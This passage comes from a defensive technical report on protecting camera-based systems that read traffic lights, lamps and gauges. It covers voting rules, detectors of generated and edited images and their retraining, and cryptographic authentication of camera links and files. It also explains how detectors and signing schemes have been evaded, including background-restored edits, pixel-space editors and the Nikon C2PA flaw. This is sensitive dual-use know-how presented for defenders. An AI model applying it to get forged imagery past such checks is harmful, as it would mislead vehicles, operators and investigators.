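Treating the colours differently avoids most of this drawback. The system could accept red under the existing rule, but accept green only if at least 95% of the readings over the last 1.5 seconds are green. A one-second flip to green would then fail. A car waiting at the line would start 1.5 seconds late, which is annoying but safe, and a car approaching from 120 metres away would have time to confirm a green light. The rule would also have prevented some of the alternating behaviour in Karlsruhe, because a brief return to green would no longer release the brakes. However, it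 does not stop a patch that produces a steady green, and it lets an attacker hold cars at a junction with only a few false red readings.

### What to do when the state is unknown

Traffic-light systems have used at least three different defaults when they can't reliably identify a light's colour. ATLAS treats "unknown" as red. The 2011 system assumed yellow when it couldn't classify a light, according to Polley and colleagues. Apollo 2.0 falls back on the last reliable colour.

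The riskiest option is to rely on a remembered reading, because the light may have changed since. The car can safely keep acting on a remembered red until it sees something else, but a remembered green needs an expiry time. ATLAS gives no weight to readings more than three seconds old, so a green light that disappears from view could still count as green for that long. This is about the length of a short yellow phase, so the reading should expire around the time the light could first turn red. But a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 40 metres in that time, so a shorter limit for green would be safer.

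Treating "unknown" as red turns many successful attacks into needless stops. In Yan and colleagues' tests on stationary cameras, the laser caused red lights to be recognized as green 20.5% of the time and to go undetected 34.6% of the time. In some of the undetected cases, Apollo's default could have let a car through on an earlier green reading, while a red default would have stopped it.

If a car stops whenever it can't read a light, anyone who can hide a light can block a junction, and a car facing a broken signal could wait forever. The car therefore needs a way to get moving again, such as asking a remote operator to look at the scene. It is normal for a light to be unreadable from 200 metres away, so the car doesn't need to respond until it must start braking to stop gently.

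### Brake lights, railway signals, panel lamps and gauges

The experiments in this section all used road traffic lights or signs, so they give no success rates for attacks on brake lights, turn signals, railway signals, panel lamps or gauges. The figures for traffic lights shouldn't be applied to these indicators, and a team that relies on any of them has to run its own tests. The checks can still be adapted to them by reasoning, though some change a lot.

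The biggest difference between traffic lights and other indicators is their default state. A traffic light always shows something, so a dark one is suspicious, but a warning lamp or brake light is dark when all is well. An attack that hides the lamp or darkens the image therefore produces a false all-clear. A monitoring system should report "off" only if it can clearly see the unlit lamp, and "unknown" otherwise. A panel can also show a green lamp for "healthy", so that the camera has a lit signal to detect, and a routine test that lights every lamp shows whether the camera can still see them.

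Brake lights, unlike traffic lights, have no fixed position on a map, but other sensors are more useful for checking them because radar directly measures whether the car ahead is slowing down. The brake light only gives earlier notice, so a car that keeps a safe distance doesn't need to rely on it.

Turn signals need a vote over a longer window. A signal that flashes 90 times a minute is dark for about a third of a second at a time, which is longer than the nine readings in ATLAS cover, so ATLAS would keep switching between "on" and "off". The window has to include at least one full on-off cycle, about two-thirds of a second.

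The map check works well for railway signals because a train's route and the position of every signal are known in advance. Many railways also send permission to proceed to the cab by radio or through the track, and the system can compare the camera's reading with that message. But trains take far longer to stop than cars, so the system has to resolve an "unknown" reading much earlier, when the signal is still tiny in the image.

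An inspection robot that reads gauges usually has time to stop, take several pictures from different angles and compare them. It can also check whether a reading is physically possible. Suppose the pressure in a tank can change by at most 0.1 bar a minute and the gauge showed 4.0 bar ten minutes ago. It should now show between 3.0 and 5.0 bar. If the picture shows 8 bar, the robot should raise an alarm and look again, because something is wrong with either the picture or the tank.

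The limits do not catch a false reading that looks normal. If the pressure has really risen to 4.9 bar and a manipulated picture shows 4.1, the reading passes. The attacker can repeat this on every visit, and the recorded pressure will stay near 4 while the real one climbs. An electronic pressure sensor with its own connection to the control room would reveal the difference. Where a gauge has no such sensor, a person should read it on site from time to time.

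## Detecting generated and edited images as generators change

The traffic-light checks in the last section compare one reading with another, so they can all fail at once if someone edits the video. A detector of generated images looks for traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. Unlike an object detector, it usually labels the whole image as either genuine or generated.

Edited photographs, in which nearly all the pixels still come from the camera, are much harder to detect than wholly generated images. They also matter more for a system that reads indicators, because changing one lamp or one digit is enough to change its decision.

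### What a detector looks for

Every camera sensor adds faint noise to its pictures, including a fixed pattern specific to that sensor. Older forensic tools look for abrupt changes in the noise or JPEG compression, which can expose an object pasted in from another photograph. *Order within Chaos* (2026) reports that these tools do much worse on AI edits, because a diffusion model replaces the sensor noise with its own traces.

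Many generators work on a small, compressed version of the picture and then enlarge it. The enlargement leaves faint, regular patterns, often grid-like, and weakens the finest detail. Both show up in frequency analysis, which separates an image into broad and fine variations.

**Reconstruction error.** A model that has learned to rebuild genuine photographs may rebuild generated areas badly. *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification* (2026) uses such a model to get a rough map of suspicious areas. It then directs the model back to those areas so that the errors there stand out more. Because the model learned only from genuine photographs, it doesn't depend on any particular generator.

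Developers can build a detector by training a small classifier on features from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned to match hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions. These detectors rely less on the finest detail, which helps when an image has been compressed.

### Learning the wrong habits

A detector learns whatever separates real from generated images in its training data, which may have little to do with how generators work. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine earlier detectors trained on ProGAN, a generator from 2017. One of them, SAFE, got 83.6% right on a test with FLUX.1, released in August 2024, but only 49.9% with Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, which is no better than guessing. The FLUX.1 images were PNG files, which keep every pixel exactly,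 while the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images were JPEGs. The researchers attribute the failure mainly to compression.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found a similar problem with edited images. Many editing tools compress the whole photograph with a network called an autoencoder, change the marked region, and decompress everything. This redraws even the pixels outside the marked region and removes some of their sensor noise. A detector can pick up the missing noise anywhere in the picture without examining the edit.

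To test this, the researchers put the original pixels back everywhere except in the edited region. The false content stayed exactly the same, but accuracy collapsed:

| Detector | Ordinary edit | Same edit, original background restored |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

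Half of the test pictures were genuine, so guessing would again give 50% accuracy. Hive caught 83.4% of the ordinary edits but only 10.2% of the restored ones. B-Free's accuracy was only 56% when the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less, as most edits did, so it is less of an exception than it looks.

The researchers confirmed the cause in another test by passing genuine photographs through the autoencoder without editing them. Corvi2023 flagged 91% of these as fake, compared with 1% of untouched photographs. The car described earlier uses a diffusion model to brighten dark images, so a detector that responds this way could flag every enhanced frame. The detector should therefore check each image before the enhancer runs.

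Several popular editing tools already let users restore the background, so someone can produce such an edit without trying to evade detection. People don't reliably detect edited images either. In a study with 153 participants, accuracy was 63.8% on ordinary edits and 56.2% on edits with restored backgrounds.

Training on restored edits improves detection, but not enough. The best mixture of ordinary and restored edits gave 69.4% accuracy on restored edits from familiar editors and 58.6% on those from an unfamiliar editor.

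A team can check whether a detector relies on misleading cues by testing it on matched controls, which are genuine photographs put through the same resizing, file format and autoencoder as the fakes, without changing their content. If the detector flags them, it is responding to the processing. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) includes such controls in a collection of 25,624 images, in which a real person, vehicle or object appears in front of a false background.

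### One changed lamp

Most of the traffic lights that Polley and colleagues labelled were about four pixels wide. If such a light is twelve pixels high, it covers 48 pixels, or about 0.002% of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame. The typical edit in Nebioglu and colleagues' tests covered about 4% of the picture, which would be about 83,000 pixels in a frame that size.

Many detectors also shrink the picture before they examine it. Reducing that frame to a width of 224 pixels, a common input size, leaves the light about half a pixel wide and removes most of the evidence. The detector should therefore examine a full-resolution crop around each sign or lamp. However, detection is harder on a crop because it contains less of the background trace. Nebioglu and colleagues found that a detector trained only on crops of the edited region was 70.7% accurate, compared with 95.2% for one trained on whole pictures.

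Several recent studies measured what happens to edited images after compression or resizing:

- *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) measured how often an edited picture looks more suspicious to a detector than a genuine one. The best score was 68%, where guessing gives 50%, and strong JPEG compression lowered it only to 66%.
- *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) scored how well a model marks the edited pixels, from 0 to 100%. It scored 49.3% on edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 29.2% on those made with the newer FLUX.1. Halving the picture's size cost about half a point in both cases. Passing the edited picture through another autoencoder cost 4.5 and 2.6 points.
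- *DinoLizer* (2025), which locates edits using features from a pretrained model, kept a steady score as JPEG quality fell from 100 to 40.

Compression made detection only slightly worse in these tests, but the first two methods were already weak without it. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* also reports that detectors tend to miss, among other things, small edits and edits that keep the original lighting and texture. A well-made change to a lamp has both properties, so detectors are likely to miss it.

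Test collections of edited images have grown quickly. *COCO-Inpaint* (Yan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides 238,302 edited images from six models. *SurFITR* (2026) has more than 137,000 altered surveillance-style images and reports that detectors trained on existing collections do worse on subtle edits in such scenes. For satellite images, *GDD* (2026) and *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) each cover detecting fakes and locating the altered area.

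Nebioglu and colleagues include 12,041 street scenes, each in genuine, edited and restored versions. They don't give separate results for signs or lamps, so a team that depends on either should make its own test set by editing frames from its own cameras with several editing tools.

### Training a vision-language model to find edits

Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, trained a model to explain in words whether a picture looks edited and then draw a box around the edit. The model produced eight answers for each picture, and training favoured those that scored higher than the others. The researchers didn't write any example explanations for it to copy.

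An answer earned one point for following the required format. For an edited picture, it also earned a score for overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. For a genuine picture, a correct answer of "no edit" earned a fixed reward. That reward needed careful tuning because, if it was too high, the model could score well by calling every picture genuine. A second model then turned the box into an exact outline.

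| Test collection | Correct decisions | Average overlap with the real edit |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSplice | 84.2% | 51.3% |
| MagicBrush | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| FFHQ-FM (faces) | 59.0% | 24.7% |
| SD_inpaint | 85.0% | 15.5% |

With this training, the model averaged 80.8% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for the best competing method and between 52% and 57% for the same model without the training. The gain is large, but the MagicBrush result is odd because the model almost always detected that a picture had been edited but often marked the wrong place. If two areas of equal size have an overlap score of 14.1%, they share only about a quarter of their area. The model may partly be picking up a trace across the whole image, as the detectors above did. Restoring the backgrounds would test this.

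The training data also included examples from all four collections, so the results don't show how well the model would detect changes made by a new editor. The model's advantage over other methods narrowed as the researchers added noise. The model also shrinks every picture to 500 by 500 pixels, which would again erase a distant lamp unless the system crops the frame first.

### Pictures found in the real world

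Scores on standard image collections can greatly overstate how well detectors work. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted.

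The detector with the best record elsewhere averaged 95.0% accuracy on eight older collections but 60.6% on this one. It caught 22.8% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the genuine photographs. If a monitoring service received 1,000 photographs a day, 10 of them fake, this detector would flag about 2 of the fakes and 17 genuine photographs.

General-purpose models such as Gemini did better, with a top score of 79.2%. Part of their advantage came from captions, visible watermarks and knowledge of the news, none of which helps with a frame from a road camera. Cropping away the text around 126 of the images reduced the share of fakes these models caught by an average of 12.8 percentage points.

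Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited images. In 17 of these pairs, most detectors classified both versions as genuine. In one pair, none of the 24 detectors distinguished the original from the edited version, in which someone had removed two parked vehicles to make it look as though a fire hazard had been cleared.

### What forgetting means

A detector needs updates as new generators appear, but training a network on new images can overwrite what it learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a detector learns three generators in turn, with these invented results:

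| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 98% | – | – | 98.0% |
| After learning B | 99% | 96% | – | 97.5% |
| After learning C | 90% | 94% | 97% | 93.7% |

Average forgetting compares the accuracy on each generator just after learning it with the accuracy at the end:

average forgetting = sum of (accuracy when learned − final accuracy) ÷ (number of generators − 1)

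A has lost 8 points and B has lost 2, so average forgetting is (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 points. C doesn't count because the detector has only just learned it.

Two reporting choices can make published figures look better or worse. Some researchers measure the loss from the best earlier score, which is 99% for A, and get 5.5 points. Others report the mean of the last column, here 96.4%, although the detector the team would use has an average accuracy of 93.7%.

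### Updating when accuracy falls below 90%

Wang and colleagues arranged 27 generators by release date, from October 2017 to August 2024, and updated their detector whenever its accuracy on a new one fell below 90%. Thirteen generators went into the updates. Each update works like this:

1. Take a small sample of the new generator's images, between 100 and 1,000 in these tests, and add distorted copies to make the sample more varied.
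2. Train the detector on them, with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier generators.
3. Mix in 500 stored images from earlier updates.
4. Average the old and new weights. For the tenth generator, the result is nine-tenths old and one-tenth new.

Averaging the old and new weights works because detectors with weights between the two often do well on both sets of images. This step adds almost no overhead and made the biggest difference. Without stored images, adding it to the other steps raised final accuracy from 81.4% to 91.0%. Using stored images as well raised it to 92.3%.

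The 90% trigger works only if someone notices the new generator and collects enough labelled images from it. With 100 test images, a detector whose true accuracy is 87% will score 90% or more nearly a quarter of the time, and the team will miss an update it needs.

Some of the apparent forgetting of old generators may come from a change in image compression. Average accuracy was 96.2% after eleven generators, all supplied as PNG files. After the next, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was supplied as JPEGs, accuracy fell to 87.4% and forgetting rose from 1.6 to 13.2 points. Saving training images from every source in the same mixture of formats is a simple precaution.

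### Adding a module for each generator

*EvoKnow* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original detector and trains a small new module for each generator, which avoids overwriting what the detector has already learned. A router selects the module to use for each image. An update needs only ten images from the new generator, plus genuine photographs from a shared pool. Peng and colleagues call the method replay-free because it stores no old generated images.

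They tested the method on the same sequence that Wang and colleagues used. Its accuracy averaged 96.32% over the 14 stages and was 94.31% at the end, with average forgetting of 4.32 points. Since the old modules never change, the forgetting must come from the router, which sometimes sends an image to a different module after an update. A team using this method should therefore test the router on old generators every time it adds a module.

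This table compares the main approaches on that sequence. The accuracy and forgetting figures come from the two papers. The entries for computation and delay are judgements.

| Method | Generated images needed | Computation | Delay | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All old and new images | Grows with every generator | Longest | 96.0% | 1.8 points |
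| Fine-tuning on new images only | 100 to 1,000 new | Small | Short | 73.9% | 23.0 points |
| Replay of some old images | The same, plus a sample of old ones | Slightly more | Short | 90.7% | 12.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, plus 500 stored | Slightly more | Short | 92.3% | 8.9 points |
| Added modules (EvoKnow) | 10 new | Small, but the detector keeps growing | Short, if the router passes its tests | 94.3% | 4.3 points |

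EvoKnow started from a newer pretrained model, which accounts for an unknown part of its lead. When Peng and colleagues tested both methods with the same pretrained model and ten images per generator, EvoKnow still performed better.

Full retraining gave the best result and may be practical for a team with only a few thousand images. It becomes a problem when the collection is very large, or when privacy rules or contracts prevent the team from keeping old images.

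### When only the cut-off has moved

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DECODE* that a detector can seem to forget a generator whose images it can still recognise. The detector still scores fake images higher than genuine ones, but training on newer images has shifted the cut-off between the two.

One remedy keeps 50 generated and 50 genuine images from each update. After the next update, it recalculates the network's final layer from all the stored images in a single step. With ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy fell to 69.5% after four generators. Recalculating the final layer alone raised it to 96.4%. A team whose detector seems to have lost accuracy on earlier generators should try this before a full retraining.

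The complete method also encourages each update to use a wide range of clues, so later updates are less likely to erase them. After eight generators, it reached 99.36% accuracy with 0.39 points of forgetting. A version with no stored images reached 99.14% with 0.70 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with EvoKnow's, because the generators were different and Cai and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier score. Unlike EvoKnow, DECODE merges each update into one network, so the detector doesn't grow.

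DECODE averaged 95.4% accuracy on eleven generators not used in its training, with a low of 91.5%. However, for four of the newest generators, the fakes came from one collection and the genuine photographs from another, so some of the accuracy may come from differences between the collections. Matched controls are meant to expose this weakness.

### Collecting new examples from fact-checks

*Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for new training images. The software collected 3,841 fact-checking articles, and a language model picked out 1,539 that discussed AI-generated images. A vision-language model then compared the pictures in those articles with the descriptions in the text and kept 2,884 of the 10,387 pictures. People checked 300 of these and found that about 92% of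 the labels were right. The mistakes included genuine photographs shared with a false story.

The researchers combined these pictures with genuine news photographs, 5% of the older training data, and up to 305 images from each of 19 recent generators. Across nine test collections, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.5% for one detector and from 75.5% to 84.6% for another. Training the first detector took only one pass through the data on a single consumer graphics card.

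Without the old data, accuracy on one collection of realistic online images fell from 79.6% to 66.2%. Keeping 5% resulted in 78.6% accuracy on that collection, and keeping 10% brought no further benefit overall.

They also simulated updates every three months through 2025. Accuracy on the recent generators rose by 11 points after the first update and was 20 points above the starting level after the fourth. The third update made the results slightly worse, so a team should compare each new version with the old one and keep the old one if it performs better.

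Fact-checks cover an image only after it has spread and someone has investigated it, and journalists rarely investigate pictures of equipment such as pressure gauges. The operator of a safety-critical system should therefore supplement images from fact-checks with edited images from its own cameras and any fakes it catches.

### A retraining timetable

Suppose a new generator appears every four weeks, and the team needs three weeks to update its detector: one to obtain samples, one to train and test, and one to install the new version.

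| Week | Event | Does the detector cover the newest generator? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Generator A appears | No |
| 3 | The update for A is installed | Yes |
| 4 | Generator B appears | No |
| 7 | The update for B is installed | Yes |
| 8 | Generator C appears | No |

The newest generator is uncovered for three weeks in every four. More generally,

average number of uncovered generators = average weeks until an update covers a generator ÷ weeks between new generators

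Here, the average number of uncovered generators at any time is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If the team starts an update only once every 13 weeks, work on a new generator begins after 6.5 weeks on average, and the update takes another three weeks. The average then rises to 9.5 ÷ 4, or about 2.4.

Faster training shortens only part of the update. If a module that needs ten images cuts the middle week to one day, the whole update still takes over two weeks. To go faster, the team also has to arrange access to new generators in advance, automate its tests and install updates more quickly. For a car, saving a week by skipping the tests would not be worth the risk.

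An uncovered generator isn't necessarily undetectable. Suppose the detector catches 60% of images from an uncovered generator and 95% once it has been updated. Over the four-week cycle, it catches an average of

(3 × 60% + 1 × 95%) ÷ 4 ≈ 69%

But an attacker can choose when to act and which generator to use, so the team should plan around 60%. Because of forgetting, the attacker can also go back to an old generator that the detector no longer recognises well.

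### Generators the defender can't sample

Defenders can buy images from some closed generators, though not always as many as they want. For example, Pantsios and colleagues obtained only 150 images from Adobe's Firefly Image 5 because of access limits.

Generators that an attacker trains or modifies and never releases are harder to defend against. The defender has no samples for measuring detection accuracy, so a drop in accuracy can't trigger an update. The timetable above doesn't apply to these generators, which might stay uncovered indefinitely.

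The defender can still prepare by training on a wider range of images. When Pantsios and colleagues trained a detector on the fact-check pictures and some old data, without any images made specifically with the recent generators, its accuracy on images from those generators rose from 71.7% to 78.6%. Pictures found online may include the output of generators that the defender can't access or even name.

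The team can estimate how a detector would do against a private generator by leaving a whole family of generators out of training and testing on that family. Leaving out only one version isn't enough. Before any updates, EvoKnow had learned only from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It scored 99.7% on version 1.5, a close relative, but 78.1% on ADM, which has a different design. The lower score is a better guide to how the detector might do against a private generator, but even it may be too high, because ADM's designers weren't trying to avoid detection.

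Some image generators and editors also lack the autoencoder whose traces many detectors depend on. When Nebioglu and colleagues tested RePaint, which edits pixels directly without an autoencoder, the detector Corvi2023 flagged only 10% of its edits. A private editor that works the same way could evade such a detector from its first use.

The absence of an alarm from one of these detectors therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a green light is really green.

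## Authenticating images from the sensor onward

A system can check that an image came unchanged from a known camera at a known time, instead of judging it by its appearance as the detectors in the last section do. The check works the same way whichever generator an attacker used and however realistic the edit looks.

### Keys, tags and counters

A hash is a short number that software computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. A hash alone doesn't stop an attacker, who can edit the image and compute a new hash to match.

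A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by including a secret key, a long random number known only to the sensor and the processor that receives its pictures:

tag = MAC(key, frame number, pixel values)

The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a tag from each frame, then sends the tag with the frame. The processor, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and accepts the frame only if the two tags match. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag. If the tag has 64 bits and the attacker sends 30 guesses a second, a correct guess takes about 20 billion years on average.

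The frame number goes up by one with each frame, and the processor rejects any frame whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. This guards against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a genuine frame of a green light, along with its valid tag, and sends it again when the light is red.

A digital signature uses two keys. The camera signs the image with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures take more computation than MACs, so MACs suit a live link better. Signatures are better as evidence for an accident investigator or a court, because the processor that checks a MAC has the same key as the camera and could have made the tag itself.

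### One frame on its way to the model

Most vehicle cameras send their pixels over a type of link called CSI-2. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that the standard version has no encryption or authentication, so hardware inserted into the link can substitute a false video. The *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, four specifications from the industry group that maintains CSI-2, adds encryption and authentication to the link.

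Suppose the car is approaching a red light and the sensor is about to capture frame 5,000. In simplified form, the protection works like this:

1. When the car started, the sensor and the processor proved their identities to each other and agreed on a key for this trip. A substitute camera without valid credentials would have failed at this point.
2. The sensor captures the red lamp and computes a tag from the pixels and the number 5,000.
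3. The sensor adds a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a code that reveals accidental errors on the cable. It has no key, so an attacker could recompute it.
4. The processor checks the CRC, then the tag, then the frame number.
5. If all three are correct, the image signal processor rebuilds the colours and the detector reads the frame.

If someone alters a frame on the cable to make the lamp look green, the frame's authentication tag no longer matches, even if the lamp covers only a few pixels. The receiver also rejects a replayed green frame from a minute ago because its frame number is out of date, and one from yesterday because the key has changed.

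The order of the checks helps distinguish faults from tampering. According to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*, the sensor applies the security layer first and the fault checks second, so the processor can remove them in reverse. A wrong CRC points to a fault such as electrical noise. A correct CRC with a wrong tag is more suspicious, because it could mean someone changed the pixels and recomputed the CRC.

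The car should treat a rejected frame as missing, so a traffic light's state becomes "unknown" if the rejections continue. An attacker who can disrupt the link can therefore still cut off the camera's images, but can't make the car accept false ones.

The commands sent to the camera need protection too. An attacker who can change the exposure setting can make the sensor produce dark frames with valid tags. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes the specification, released in December 2025, that protects these commands.

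### Added data and delay

The processor can check one tag per frame or many. A raw frame of 1,920 by 1,232 pixels, at 12 bits per pixel, is about 3.5 megabytes. One 16-byte tag would add 0.0005% to that, and a tag for each row would add about 0.6%. With a tag for each row, the processor can find an error before the whole frame has arrived.

Computation is the bigger problem. Jang built a prototype on a general-purpose programmable chip, and it took about ten million clock cycles to process each frame. Video at 30 frames a second would need 300 million cycles a second, more than the design could manage in practice. At 100 million, each frame would take a tenth of a second, so the chip could process only one frame in three, and a car at 30 mph would travel 1.3 metres during that time. Jang concluded that the job needs dedicated hardware.

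Even with such hardware, power and heat are limited inside a camera. In *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements* (2025), Hawkes and Wietfeldt, who co-chair the group that wrote the specifications, cite these limits as a reason for allowing partial protection, where the tag covers only the more important data in each frame. Partial protection is risky for a camera that reads traffic lights, because a light can appear almost anywhere in the picture and an attacker can freely edit whatever the tag leaves out. A team should protect the whole frame unless it can show that the unprotected part never affects a decision.

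The start-up step also takes time, which matters for a reversing camera that the driver needs immediately. The MIPI Alliance planned an optional mode for 2026 that halves the number of handshake operations.

### Availability in vehicles

Carmakers can buy the parts to build the MIPI protection into new vehicles. In *Securing Camera Data*, Neustadter and Kalra (2026) announced a ready-made chip design for it from their company, Synopsys. This availability doesn't show that cars on the road have the protection, and neither that paper nor MIPI Alliance's overview names a production car that uses it. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the link is authenticated and whether the protection is switched on, since the lowest setting applies none.

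There is even less evidence for medical imaging. Hawkes and Wietfeldt mention endoscopes, the cameras doctors use inside the body, as an application of newer image sensors, but give no example of an endoscope with an authenticated link.

### Stored pictures and permitted processing

Suppose the car nearly hits someone at the junction, and its computer saves frame 5,000 as a JPEG for investigators. The sensor's tag can't be used to check this file, because colour reconstruction and compression have changed nearly every pixel value. The computer therefore has to check the raw frame against its tag, process it in a protected part of the chip, and sign the result.

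The main standard for such signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers. The camera or computer attaches a manifest, a signed record that contains a hash of the picture and describes where the picture came from and what software did to it. In C2PA's example, a newspaper crops a photograph and darkens its edges, and the edited file's manifest lists both changes and links to the original.

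The car's manifest could list colour correction, compression and, if it ran, the diffusion enhancer. An investigator who sees a strange detail on a sign would then know that the enhancer might have added it. The car should also save the frame from before enhancement, because a list of changes isn't enough to recover it.

The investigator also has to know whose key signed the file. A certificate, signed by a recognised authority, links a public key to its owner. C2PA (2025) describes an official list of trusted authorities that replaces an unofficial one, which C2PA planned to freeze on 1 January 2026. Software that checks files against only the old list may not recognise newer cameras. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, a conformance programme now tests whether products create, sign and read manifests correctly.

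Version 2.3 of the standard, launched in February 2026, extended it to live video for broadcasting and streaming.

### Signed video from monitoring cameras

Video compression makes signing harder, because most frames store only the changes from other frames. The frames are arranged in groups, each starting with a complete frame that the rest depend on. The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for networked security cameras, builds its signatures around these groups.

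The camera hashes the complete frame, I, and then hashes each later frame, F, together with it:

hash of F = H( H(I), H(F) )

At the end of each group of frames, the camera puts the frame hashes into a small document with a counter, the start and end times, and the hash of the first frame in the previous group. It signs the document and inserts it into the video. The counter and the link to the previous group reveal whether someone has removed or reordered groups.

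If someone deletes the fifth frame of an eight-frame group because it shows a warning lamp switching on, the combined hash for the group no longer matches. The checking software compares the frames with the list one by one and reports that one is missing. A low-bitrate mode leaves out the list to save data, so the software can detect only that something in the group is wrong.

Hashing every frame with a common 32-byte hash adds about 7.7 kilobits a second at 30 frames a second, or 0.2% of a 4-megabit-per-second stream. Signatures, certificates and other data add more. Delay is a bigger problem for live use. ONVIF recommends signing at least every five seconds or so, and a viewer can't confirm a frame until the signature arrives. A car at 30 mph covers 67 metres in five seconds, so this design suits recordings and slow-changing gauges but not braking.

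Some monitoring cameras already sign their video. Axis, a camera manufacturer, ties each signature to the identity of the individual camera. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, the common standard that products will have to follow, is still a release candidate, with the final version due at the end of 2026. It covers video encoders as well as cameras, so an operator could connect an old camera to a signing encoder. That would protect the video from the encoder onward, but not on the cable between the camera and the encoder.

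ONVIF became a liaison member of C2PA in June 2025, as reported in Security Today's *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video* (2025).

### Proving when a photograph was taken

A monitoring service that accepts uploaded photographs has to rely on other people's cameras. Many of these cameras sign a picture only after processing it. Apple (2026) criticises this because false pixels can be inserted before signing, either between the sensor and the processor or through a compromised operating system. In September 2026, the company introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in which the sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture.

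The mode also limits when the picture could have been taken. The phone collects a signed time from Apple's servers about every 15 minutes on average, and another after the photograph. If the first is 14:00 and the second is 14:09, the phone took the picture between those times. Changing the date on the phone's clock doesn't affect these limits.

In a case like the Carlisle Bridge photograph, which stopped trains after an earthquake, a signed time from after the earthquake would rule out an old photograph. But the two times don't show where the phone was, so a new photograph of a different damaged bridge would still pass that check.

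Apple's servers then turn the signed sensor data into a viewable picture, using software that outside experts can inspect. Because the data must be uploaded, the method suits inspection reports better than a moving car. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's plan to deal with fraudulent pictures that get through by revoking either one photograph or every photograph from a particular sensor.

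### Authentic pictures of misleading scenes

A signature stays valid even when someone has altered the scene or the light. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA isn't meant to directly establish whether content is trustworthy.

For the car approaching the junction, an authenticated camera link would have these results:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the red lamp to green on the cable | Rejected because the tag is wrong |
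| Someone replays a recent green frame | Rejected because the frame number is too low |
| Someone connects a substitute camera | Rejected because it has no valid credentials |
| Malicious software edits the frame after the check | Accepted |
| The enhancer alters a sign after the check | Accepted, though a processing record shows that the enhancer ran |
| Someone puts stickers on a stop sign or a false sign on a wall | Accepted |
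| Someone shines a laser or pulsed light into the lens | Accepted |

Of the five threats ranked earlier for this car, the link check stops only the edited video stream, which came last.

The simplest way to get a fake image signed is to photograph it on a screen. Developers raised this problem with Apple's system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses it by checking whether the subject is three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, Sony's service covers still photographs but not video. The depth check wouldn't help with stickers on a stop sign, because the street around the sign is real and has depth.

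### When cameras sign false images

Signing systems have also failed at authentication itself. In 2010 and 2011, the security company ElcomSoft announced that it had broken the image authentication in Canon and Nikon cameras by extracting the signing keys from their software. Anyone with such a key can sign any picture, and Jang says the extraction compromised both systems entirely. Newer designs keep the key in protected hardware and give each camera its own, so one stolen key doesn't compromise every camera of that model.

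In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, and within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that could be exploited without a stolen key. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack eventually got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

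Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem. Cameras that hadn't connected to Nikon's service since the revocation could go on signing, and the available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made the tools run that check, the false pictures failed. An operator should therefore test its verification software with a revoked certificate before relying on it, and decide what a vehicle should do when it can't connect to fetch the latest revocations.

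Removing a signature is easier than forging one. ONVIF acknowledges that anyone can turn signed video into unsigned video by deleting the documents inserted during signing. The receiver therefore has to know which cameras sign and reject unsigned video from them. It can't reject all unsigned video, because most older cameras can't sign. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA information can count against a picture, which would wrongly cast doubt on a genuine photograph from an old camera.

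### When authentication is worth more than detection

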